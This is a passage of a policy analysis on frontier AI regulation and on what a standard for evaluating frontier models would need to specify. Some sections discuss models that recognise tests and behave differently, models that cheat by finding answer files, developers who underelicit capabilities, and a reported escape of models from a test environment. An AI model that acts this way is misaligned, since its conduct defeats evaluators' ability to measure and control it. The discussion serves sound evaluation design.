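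The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem of payment because the evaluators work for the government. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may still come to see things its way, or hope for a job there. The draft's most obvious weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, which Hashim calls "a very, very long wait", though its emergency powers would begin almost at once.

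### Auditors by 31 December

The White House has moved faster than Congress. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that leading AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

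The deadline may show whether enough qualified auditors exist. It also requires developers to hire auditors before any federal system exists to license them. No Under Secretary approves an auditor's methods and no statute defines acceptable risk, so two developers could meet the deadline with very different audits. One audit might test models for weapons knowledge, while another might confirm that the developer's committees met as scheduled.

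Early appointments could also shape a later law. By the time Congress agrees on a licence, the firms that developers choose this December will have experience, staff and access, making them the natural first applicants. The new licensing system will have a head start if the developers have chosen well, but if they chose firms for their leniency, the regulator will have to refuse a licence to the only firms with a track record.

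### Should the government set the standard?

The argument for government-set standards starts from NTIA's point that limits on risk are a policy choice, which a private verifier has no more authority to make than a committee of engineers does. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs put it more bluntly when her office announced the SAFE AI Act: "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

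Government standards would also apply the same test to every developer, so a regulator could compare results and companies could not seek out a more lenient verifier. The government also knows more about some risks. Much of what an evaluator would need to know about biological or nuclear weapons is secret, and officials may be unwilling to share it with a private firm.

Supporters of private verification answer that the tests will soon be outdated. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the July FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. He is right that a statute is a poor place for a test method. But the SAFE AI Act would let an agency set the standards, and an agency can revise its rules without a vote in Congress. Jacobs described the proposal as "built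 to adapt as the technology changes".

King's argument is stronger as a point about agencies, which have to consult, publish reasons and defend their rules in court. Even the FAA sometimes took years to correct a standard. Agencies also have to recruit testers from companies that pay far more. A private verifier can change its methods within a week if its plan allows it. The July bill gives verifiers some freedom to do this, and relies on an official to notice if they fail to update their methods.

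Politics is another reason for caution. Lau and colleagues note that Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in the same month that he signed the accord. If the executive can tighten a standard quickly, it can also loosen it quickly or apply it more leniently to a favoured company. Private verifiers would not solve this problem, since the same executive would license them. State laws offer some protection, which may be why the SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe it as a floor and not a ceiling.

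Those who want lighter rules worry most about the power to stop a release. Anthropic's draft, which would also displace some state laws, would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a short list of causes. A narrow power gives investors and customers more certainty and protects developers from an official who blocks a model on a hunch. But Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. Imminence would be hard to show for a model that might help someone build a weapon over several months.

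Neither side says much about standards bodies, but both would need the test methods such bodies can produce. If the government sets the acceptance threshold, it still needs a reproducible way to measure a model against it. If several IVOs do the judging, a shared test method would let the Under Secretary tell whether they disagree about the model or just ran different tests. The July FRONTIER Act comes closest to addressing this need in its section on emergency orders. If the Secretary of Commerce has published methods relevant to the danger, the Secretary must apply them to the model before making the finding required for a final order. The bill does not say where those methods should come from.

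## What a standard for evaluating frontier models would have to specify

A standards body could supply the methods that these laws leave open, but it would have to settle much more than which questions to ask a model. Suppose a committee wants to test whether a frontier model would help a criminal without specialist skills break into a company's computer network. Its standard would need at least the following parts (the figures are only illustrative):

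| Part | What the standard might require |
|---|---|
| Risk | An unskilled criminal breaks into a company's network |
| Capability that stands for the risk | Finding and exploiting a weakness without expert guidance |
| Tasks | 200 simulated networks that the developer has never seen |
| Elicitation | Common hacking tools and 100 hours of work on prompts |
| Attempts | 10 at each network |
| Model version and safeguards | The version for release, with safeguards on and then off |
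| Statistics | A 95 per cent upper bound on the share of networks breached |
| Acceptance threshold | An upper bound below 5 per cent |
| Reporting | Settings, full logs and the result for each network |

A developer that can choose its own number of attempts, or its own elicitation budget, can often choose its own result too.

### From the risk to the tasks

A laboratory cannot directly test the risk that criminals will use a model for break-ins, because it would have to give them the model. It tests a capability instead and hopes that the risk rises with the capability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the EU, recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they run any tests and justify the link between the tasks and the real world.

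Exercise results can overstate or understate what a model can do in practice. A model may solve tidy exercises, each with one planted flaw, but fail on a real company's old and badly documented machines. It may also fail every exercise on its own but still be very useful to a person who can fill in the steps it misses.

An uplift study tests whether a model helps people do a task. One group attempts the task with the model, another uses only the usual resources, such as internet search, and the evaluators compare the results. The groups have to be fairly large. If 6 of 20 people succeed with the model and 3 of 20 succeed without it, the difference could easily be luck.

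CAISI announced draft guidance on these studies on 24 November in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the name the Trump administration wants people to use for AI (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, 2026). CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the older name is still common.

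Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) warns of a gap between benchmark scores and real-world results. It draws on more than 500 runs of 14 frontier models, which researchers there scored on twelve measures of reliability. A committee could narrow the gap by using more realistic tasks, but these cost more to build and are harder to score consistently.

The tasks must also be new to the model. If the simulated networks have been published online, a model may have learned the answers in training. In a test for a dangerous capability, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer error. In a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, it can make the model look safer than it is, because a model trained on the test questions may pass while refusing few other harmful requests.

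NIST already runs an evaluation programme with secret tasks. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported its launch in July, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* adds that it starts with models that handle both images and text. A standard for frontier models could work similarly, with a public method, a few sample tasks and a secret set held by a trusted body. Outsiders would then have to rely on that body's assurance that the secret tasks were good.

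A standard would also have to specify who or what scores the answers. Assessing a plan for breaching a network is harder than recognising that a network has been breached, and evaluators often use another AI model to do the scoring. The International Network asks them to check a sample of that model's scores against human scores. It also warns that automatic scoring tempts evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily instead of what they wanted to know.

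### Which model, and how hard to try

A standard has to set a minimum elicitation effort for dangerous-capability tests, meaning how hard the developer must try to bring out what the model can do. Developers usually want high scores on benchmarks, so they try without being required to, but in a dangerous-capability test a low score is the good result, and a developer can get one by giving up early.

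Under the EU code of practice, evaluators should make enough effort to match what realistic misusers could get out of the model. This is a sensible principle, but one developer may assume that means an amateur, and another a foreign intelligence service. A standard would have to specify which attacker to assume, or directly set the hours, tools and computing power that evaluators must use.

The standard would also have to specify whether models are tested under identical conditions or equally good ones. A model that responds badly to the wording of a shared prompt will look safer than it is, but if each laboratory writes the best prompt it can, the result depends partly on the laboratory's skill. The International Network recommends the same scoring for every model but lets the prompts vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do. A committee could require both a fixed run to compare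 models and an open-ended run to judge danger.

Evaluators who adjust prompts until the score rises may end up with prompts that suit only the tasks they used. To avoid this, the same guidance suggests adjusting the prompts on 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks and keeping the rest for the final result. It calls this split a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. For the 200 simulated networks, the rule might leave 50 for the final test.

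The standard then has to specify which version of the model is being evaluated. Companies that serve the same model to customers may run it at lower numerical precision or let it process less text at once, and either change can alter its abilities. Developers also update models after release. A standard would need a rule on which changes require a new test. Otherwise, a developer could rely indefinitely on a result from a version no longer in use.

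Testing a model with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer can get from it, while testing with them off comes closer to showing what someone who stole the weights could get. If a model is acceptable only with its safeguards on, the developer needs good security as well as good filters. Evaluators should at least report which configuration they tested and why, along with any attempts to get around the safeguards.

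Testing a frontier model can be dangerous, which is unusual among product tests. PYMNTS mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. NIST has since published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. A standard that requires a laboratory to give a model hacking tools and the laboratory's best prompts should presumably also specify how to contain the model.

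### How many attempts count

If a model has a 2 per cent chance of breaching a particular network on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is therefore about 87 per cent.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 34 | 49.7% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
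| 100 | 87% |

If the standard counts a network as breached when the chance of success is above 50 per cent, the model crosses that threshold at the thirty-fifth attempt. A developer that stops at 10 attempts can report a result below the threshold for the same model.

The right number of attempts to allow a model in testing depends on what the attacker can do. Someone trying to break into a network can see at once whether an attempt worked, and may be able to keep trying with little effort until one does. Someone with 100 different instructions for making a poison, two of them correct, still has to find out which two. One hundred attempts may therefore be a fair test of the hacking risk but much too harsh a test of the poison risk, unless the poisoner has a laboratory and the patience to test the instructions.

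The calculation also fails if the attempts are not independent. A model might average 2 per cent across 50 networks because it always breaches one and never the other 49. Even with a hundred attempts at each network, it would breach only that one. A model with a 2 per cent chance of breaching every network would have the same average, so the standard should require results for each task. It should also specify how evaluators combine the attempts, since "at least one success", "a success in most attempts" and "the average success rate" measure different things.

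### What a clean record proves

Suppose evaluators test whether a model refuses requests for help with an attack, and it refuses in all 300 independent attempts. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because failures might not have shown up in 300 attempts.

If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

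(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

If 300 trials produce no failures, the strongest claim evaluators can make with 95 per cent confidence is that the true failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If the rate were higher, 300 trials without a failure would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. To claim a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, they would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

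If users make 100,000 dangerous requests a day, a model with a failure rate just under 1 per cent gives almost 1,000 harmful answers a day, while a model with a failure rate of one in a million gives one every ten days.

Evaluators could run three million trials by copying the model. If one trial takes an hour, 10,000 copies could finish in under two weeks. Making the trials independent is harder. Three million prompts made by changing a few words in 3,000 originals could tell the evaluators little more than the originals would, and the upper bound they could justify on the failure rate might be closer to one in a thousand. The requests also have to resemble those that real users will make, because running more trials doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample.

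A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6 per cent, and evaluators would need about 470 trials with no second failure to bring it below 1 per cent. If a developer fixes the problem and reruns the same 300 trials, a clean result shows only that it fixed what it had already found. Developers could also exploit repeated testing, because a model with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A developer that runs the whole test 14 times has a slightly better than even chance of at least one clean run, and could publish only that one. The standard should therefore require developers to report every run.

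The network example has a similar problem. With 50 networks left for the final test, a model that breaches none of them has an upper bound on its breach rate of nearly 6 per cent, so even an incapable model would miss the 5 per cent acceptance threshold. The committee would need at least 59 networks in the final set. Alternatively, it could apply the threshold to the observed rate, but then a model could pass after a test on only five networks. This choice affects safety because it determines whether uncertainty counts against the developer or in its favour.

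CAISI has published advice on the statistics of benchmark evaluation. NIST's *New Report*, which announces NIST AI 800-3, criticises common ways of analysing benchmarks for leaving assumptions unstated, mixing up different measures or misstating uncertainty. For that document, NIST tested 22 frontier language models on three popular benchmarks and estimated how well each model would do on similar questions outside the benchmarks. A regulator needs this estimate because someone using a model to attack a power grid will not use the exact wording of a test question.

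### What an average leaves out

A score also depends on whether a model must get something right once or every time. Suppose a model refuses 97 per cent of harmful requests, and each answer is independent of the others. If the test puts each request in five wordings and counts it as refused only when the model refuses all five, the score falls to 0.97^5, or about 86 per cent.

If a standard set the pass mark at 95 per cent, this model would pass on the single-try measure but fail on the consistent one. Safeguards need the stricter measure because a filter that usually blocks a request for a weapon does little to stop someone who can rephrase the request.

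Evaluators should look at a model's best performance when testing for a dangerous capability, because one success in many attempts may be enough to cause harm. They should look at a safeguard's worst performance, so the same average score could be reassuring about one and worrying about the other.

An average can also hide how few scenarios a result depends on. Evaluators might run each model as an agent through 25 scenarios, with the same number of runs in each, and count how often it cheats. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent, and one that always cheated in two would score 8 per cent. Replacing a few scenarios could therefore reverse the ranking of two models, however many times the evaluators ran each scenario. A standard should set a minimum number of different scenarios as well as a minimum number of runs.

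Cheating can also spoil a test meant to measure something else, because a model that finds the answer file in the test environment may get full marks for a skill it does not have. The International Network suggests cutting off internet access where a task does not need it, isolating the environment and scanning the logs for shortcuts. Evaluators testing for a dangerous capability should not simply discard such runs, because finding an unintended way through a computer system is close to what they are testing for.

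### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in the test as it would in use. Some frontier models may not, just as Volkswagen's cars performed differently in emissions tests than on the road. The International Network cautions that a model's behaviour may change when the input contains clues that it is being evaluated. Such clues are unlikely to be present in real use.

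If a new model recognises more often than its predecessor that it is being tested, its scores on behavioural tests may be weaker evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. The two models could therefore get the same scores without behaving equally well outside the tests.

Running more trials does not help if a model may behave differently when it treats a situation as a test. Three million runs without a failure would tightly bound its failure rate in those situations, but would not bound its failure rate in others.

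The International Network asks evaluators to report any signs that a model recognised it was being tested alongside the results, and to discuss how they affect the results' validity. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and says that how to measure this hidden awareness is an open research question. A rule that only required disclosure could therefore reward a developer whose model had learned not to mention that it recognised a test.

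A standard could also state what happens to a result when a model shows signs of recognising the test. It might require the evaluators to repeat the test under more realistic conditions, or to rely more on records of actual use, much as Europe added road tests to laboratory tests for cars. Until somebody can measure hidden awareness of being tested, a good score on a behaviour test is weaker evidence than its confidence interval suggests. Success on a test of ability is more reliable evidence, because a model cannot fake a working attack, but after a failure the evaluators have to consider whether the model was performing at its full ability.

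### What existing documents cover

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, requires no particular test of any model. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* is a draft for adopting it in Europe.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing. Part 2 appeared in November 2025, and ISO (2025) describes it as a guide to applying an existing series of software-testing standards to AI, using a system's risks to choose suitable tests. It helps a company organise its testing, but a general guide of 34 pages cannot supply a test of whether a model would help someone make biological weapons.

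More relevant parts of ISO/IEC 42119 are still in development. Part 3, on verification and validation, had reached a second final draft by February 2026, according to ISO/IEC, and ISO (2026) still listed it as a draft in August. ISO and IEC registered Part 7, on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), in April 2025. It was still at that early stage in late August 2026, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body.

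Singapore proposed Part 8, on testing systems that generate text. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) called it the first international standard of its kind for generative AI. Its planned contents match the table at the start of this section more closely than those of the other parts, since ISO lists red teaming, the interpretation of results and documentation. In mid-2026 it was a newly registered project with a working draft. All four parts are technical specifications, which ISO publishes when a subject is still developing or members are not ready to agree on a full standard.

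Government guidance has moved faster. In January 2026, CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing the tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The agency presents it as voluntary and acknowledges that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". In July, the International Network still cited the January draft.

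The International Network's document gives the fullest public account of elicitation and settings, but it leaves out much of what matters most for frontier models, including red teaming, uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. It also leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other documents. In the network example, it would help a laboratory more with a quiz on hacking than with a simulated attack.

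Other guidance fills some of the gaps. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported in October that the UK's AI Security Institute had published technical guidance on weaknesses in the testing of frontier models. In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world effects of many kinds of AI system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has published technical reports on capability assessments, risk thresholds, mitigations and outside assessment. The Forum's reports describe how leading developers approach these problems, which is useful to a committee, but they do not bind anyone to a common pass mark.

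The safety chapter of the EU code is the only one of these documents with a direct role in a law on frontier models. The International Network notes that the chapter's Appendix 3 requires model evaluations to show internal validity (the test supports its own conclusion), external validity (the conclusion holds outside the laboratory) and reproducibility (others can repeat the result). These are good requirements, but the code does not supply a test that meets them. Signatories also set their own criteria for accepting a risk, and must explain and justify them.

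| Part | Closest existing text | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and capability | EU code | An agreed capability to test for each risk |
| Tasks | NIST AI 800-2 and International Network | Shared tasks for catastrophic risks |
| Elicitation | International Network and EU code | A minimum effort |
| Attempts | International Network | A set number for each kind of attacker |
| Version and safeguards | International Network | A rule on which changes require a new test |
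| Statistics | NIST AI 800-3 | A required level of confidence |
| Acceptance threshold | Developers' own frameworks | A common limit |
| Reporting | NIST AI 800-2 and International Network | A duty to report every run |

Most of the missing items are decisions that turn advice into a requirement. NTIA explains that standards bodies write requirements with "shall" and guidelines with "should", and that guidelines are not a compliance regime. The International Network's text mostly uses "should". When the FAA wanted applicants to follow an advisory guide on electrical loads, it replaced "should" with "must", but the steps had already been agreed on.

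The US government also has a testing framework that outsiders cannot assess. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had finished it by 3 August without disclosing the document or its metrics. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but a secret method is harder to defend, because outsiders cannot tell whether a pass means anything and a developer cannot check its model before the official test.

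### Standardising the method before the pass mark

Some existing texts cover part of the test method, but none sets a common pass mark for catastrophic risk. Critics can reasonably question the method's usefulness if nobody knows which scores indicate danger.

They object that no one can yet convert a test result into a probability of catastrophe. Suppose a model breaches 5 per cent of the simulated networks. To estimate the chance of a disaster this year from that result, a regulator would need to know how many criminals will try, how many will get past the safeguards, how many would have succeeded without the model, and how often defenders will stop them. If experts' estimates of each quantity differ tenfold, their final answers can differ ten-thousandfold, an uncertainty so large that the test result hardly matters. The July FRONTIER Act would nevertheless have had verifiers weigh a model's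 benefits against the probability and size of a catastrophe.

The objection is correct about the present state of evaluation, and better benchmark statistics will not answer it. But regulators can use measurements before they can turn them into probabilities. Since 2002, NIST has tested commercial face recognition systems and published their accuracy. NTIA credits these tests with showing how accurate the systems were overall and identifying differences in accuracy by race or gender. Nobody had to agree first on how large a difference was acceptable. The measurements gave people something definite to argue about and let them compare different companies' products.

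If every frontier developer reported results from the same test under the same conditions, a regulator could see which model was unusually capable of carrying out an attack and ask for stronger safeguards. It could also see whether this year's model was much more capable than last year's. Without a common method, an apparent jump in capability might come from better prompts.

Comparable results also let a regulator set a pass mark that does not depend on a probability. The regulator could require that a new model be no more helpful to an attacker than one already in public use, since releasing it would then add little risk. But if the reference model is updated each year, small permitted increases could add up to a large one. Keeping the same reference model would prevent that, although that model might itself have been too dangerous to release.

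If a model cannot complete even the easy steps of an attack when testers try hard to elicit them, that evidence is nearly enough on its own to show that the model probably adds little risk, however many criminals there are. This argument worked better for weaker models. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so fewer of them will fail the easy steps.

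When NIST tested face recognition, it could compare an answer with the person in the photograph. Evaluators of frontier models have no comparable record of catastrophes against which to check a hacking score, so a committee could standardise a precise and repeatable test that measures the wrong thing. The committee can reduce this risk by stating what the test is meant to predict and what evidence would show that it fails to do so. It should also check the test on several models in several laboratories. ASTM does something similar for physical tests, and its standards normally state how much results vary between laboratories. Such a statement for a model evaluation would help show whether two competent laboratories would agree, without requiring anyone to choose a pass mark.

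The legal effect of following a standard should match what the standard contains. A developer that follows a method standard could fairly be presumed to have tested its model properly, but the model should not be presumed safe. A company's advertising may blur the two, since most customers will take "tested to an international standard" to mean that the model passed.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

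Engineers can say how often a model failed a test, and perhaps how that rate compares with another model's, but they have no special knowledge of how much danger the public should accept in exchange for cheaper software or faster medical research. NTIA notes that NIST's framework for managing AI risk relies on laws and regulations for guidance on how much risk to tolerate.

Committees set safety limits in other fields, such as the ASTM committee's limits on how far a small aeroplane may roll in a stall, and few people would want Congress to decide these instead. But the FAA reviewed those limits and could learn from past accidents, and the people most at risk had chosen to board the aircraft. A frontier model that helped somebody release a pathogen would harm people who had never used it and might not know it existed. Their interests are hard to represent in a committee that seeks agreement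 only among its participants.

Consensus is also a poor way to choose a limit when members disagree about values. Another experiment can resolve a dispute over a measurement, but not a disagreement between a member who would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and one who would accept only 1 in a million. The committee may pick a number in between, adopt a vague word such as "appropriate", or leave the number out. Leaving it out is the most honest option, provided somebody else then supplies it.

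International bodies face an even wider range of views. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three ways for governments to cooperate on frontier standards. It considers safety thresholds best suited to a group of like-minded states, such as the ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, because thresholds reflect the participants' values and appetite for risk. Such a group could respond quickly and has the expertise, but the paper rates its legitimacy as low. ISO and IEC's AI committee has a much broader membership, so the paper rates it as more legitimate, but also as slower and less expert.

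Low legitimacy is a drawback here because a pandemic or a cyberattack would not stop at the borders of the states that set the limit. Countries outside the group could at least set a stricter limit for models sold in their own markets. They would need test results they could trust and compare, which is a good argument for having more countries agree on test methods than on thresholds.

A legislature or regulator cannot set a numerical limit and leave everything else to the engineers. A limit of 50 per cent means something different with 10 attempts than with 100. Raising the required confidence or the elicitation budget makes the same limit stricter. A committee that controlled these settings could therefore loosen the government's limit without changing its wording.

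The public authority should therefore choose both the threshold and the test settings that determine whether a model meets it. The committee can make that choice easier by requiring laboratories to report results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, with safeguards on and off, and to state the uncertainty. Officials who do not know how to attack a network could then see that a model that looks harmless on its first attempt succeeds 87 per cent of the time when an attacker can keep trying.

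## How standards could keep pace with changing capabilities

Any test that a committee agrees on for frontier models will go out of date. If every new model can breach all 200 simulated networks in a test, a regulator can no longer tell from the results which model needs stronger safeguards. An outdated test of the safeguards themselves is more dangerous, because developers learn to block the attacks in the test while criminals move on to others. A model can then score better each year without becoming safer. A committee might have to replace such tests every few months, but standards bodies usually take years to update a standard.

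### Where the time goes

ISO and the European standards bodies take a text through similar stages:

| Stage | What happens | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start | Up to 3 months |
| Drafting | Experts write the text and committee members comment on it | No fixed length, often more than a year |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote, and outsiders can comment | 12 weeks |
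| Comment resolution | The experts answer the comments | No fixed length |
| Final vote | National bodies accept or reject the finished text | 8 weeks |

The dates in the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) fit this pattern. Four enquiries on AI standards in late 2025 and early 2026 each lasted exactly 12 weeks. Opening an enquiry can also take time. ISO registered a draft on AI system logging on 17 September 2025, but a translation period delayed the start of voting until 18 November.

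The enquiry and the final vote take about five months in total, so most of a three-year project is spent writing the text and answering comments. A standards body would still be slow if it abolished voting.

### The AI Act record

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023. The two bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and the extended one in August, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

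In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. They asked JTC 21, the joint AI committee, to set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed JTC 21's standards to skip the final vote and be published after a positive enquiry vote.

EN 18286, which covers the quality management system a provider needs under the Act, was the first of the requested standards to appear. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026), and published it in October. Adoption came about 38 months after the request. Much of that time passed before the project was approved. ETUC (2024) reported JTC 21's approval of the proposal only in September 2024, 16 months after the request. Drafting took about another 13 months, and the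 enquiry and the remaining steps before adoption took just over eight.

The last part went faster than planned. When the draft went to enquiry on 30 October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) gave 31 January 2027 as the expected publication date, but the standard came out about three months earlier. The Commission's review before citation takes additional time.

By October 2026 the other requested standards were still in development. Work on the risk management standard, prEN 18228, began on 9 April 2024, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*. The experts hoped to finish the draft by mid-December 2025, but it did not go to national bodies for enquiry until May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) says the German consultation closed on 11 November. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but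 does not specify an acceptable level.

At the end of 2025, JTC 21 planned to send its drafts on transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness to enquiry in January and February 2026. Its experts were still preparing working drafts on datasets and bias.

### How the delay changed the law

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the duties for most high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, would have applied a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the duties only once standards and other support tools were available.

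Under that proposal, a company that disliked the duties could have postponed them by slowing down the committee. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, passed in the first half of 2026 and set new fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, citing the late standards as one reason. Fixed dates weaken the incentive to stall, although a legislature that has moved its dates once may move them again.

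Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. This is a fair criticism of the new dates, since 16 extra months will not by themselves improve a draft standard. But Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and faster standards would not resolve that.

Frontier developers, who already had the code of practice, got no comparable delay.

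### How far models move while a committee works

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a software task that would take a human expert two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster.

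If a measure like this doubles every D months, and a standard takes T months to produce, then by the time the standard appears models will have moved on by a factor of

2^(T/D).

In METR's original data, METR (2026) reported, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. After METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for the period since 2023 was 131 days, or about 4.3 months. For EN 18286, T is 38 months, which gives:

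- 2^(38/7) ≈ 43 at the slower rate
- 2^(38/4.3) ≈ 450 at the faster rate

Suppose that when the Commission made its request, models could handle tasks that take an expert five minutes. By the time the standard was ready, they would handle tasks that take an expert about three and a half hours at the slower rate, or a full working week at the faster rate.

| Time to produce the standard | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.3 months |
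|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 7 times |
| 22 months (EN 18286 from project approval) | 9 times | 35 times |
| 38 months (EN 18286 from request) | 43 times | 450 times |

These figures are rough because small errors in the doubling time, D, have large effects. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, which is reassuring for a forecast of next year's models. But over 38 months, a 10 per cent error in D could put the answer anywhere between about 260 and 900.

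A time horizon 450 times longer also does not make a model 450 times more dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how task difficulty for AI changes with task length. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

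There is also a dispute about whether benchmark tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares projections based on METR's time-horizon measure with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own AI use. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI recorded and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than projected. If breaking into a company is as messy as working in one, a hacking test based on tidy exercises might exaggerate how quickly the danger is growing. The test would still go out of date just as quickly, because that depends on progress on its own tasks.

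METR's test shows how quickly this can happen. Its first set of tasks appeared in March 2025 and a larger set in January 2026, both while EN 18286 was in preparation. By March 2026 the larger set was "nearly saturated", according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the set had too few tasks hard enough to find the model's limit. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

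A faster standards committee would still run short of hard tasks for testing AI models. METR ran out within months, even though it has no national delegations to consult or ballots to hold. Such tasks are expensive to build and check. METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

EN 18286 will stay current much longer than a standard for testing frontier models would, because the way a company should keep records and assign responsibility doesn't depend on how long a task its model can complete. The Commission has not requested a testing standard. If it requested one in January 2027 and the work again took 38 months, the standard would be ready in March 2030.

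### Stable requirements with replaceable tests

One remedy is to separate the parts of a standard that go out of date quickly from those that last longer. For the network test, the main text could require ten attempts at each network, full logs and a stated confidence level. The 200 networks would go in an annex or a separate library, and a smaller group could replace them several times a year.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* recommends something similar. General standards would define the methods and the form of the evidence, while profiles for each sector would set the thresholds. Providers would test against libraries of simulated threats, and the standard would require periodic updates to the libraries.

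The small-aircraft standards already work partly this way, since the umbrella document F3264 stays in place while the committee revises the standards it lists. JTC 21 made a similar split when it put aside a catalogue of AI risks to finish the risk management standard sooner. It planned to start on the catalogue in 2026. Without the catalogue, a provider using the standard may more easily overlook a risk.

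Once a new set of tasks exists, testing a model on it doesn't take long. METR needs at least one to two weeks for about 1,000 runs, including human checks for cheating.

If the annex contains binding requirements, it is part of the standard, and the committee normally has to put any change through the same procedure as the main text. The Commission would then have to cite the new edition. Updates would be much faster only if the standard pointed to a library of tasks that another body maintains, but that body could then make the test easier or harder without a vote. Regulators would also find it difficult to compare this year's models with last year's if the tasks change. Keeping a fifth of the old tasks in each new set would help, though developers might train on them.

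### Faster documents and better first drafts

Standards bodies also publish documents that need less agreement than a full standard, such as technical specifications. These aren't necessarily quick to produce. ISO chose this form for its series on testing AI, and the part on red teaming was still at an early stage after 16 months.

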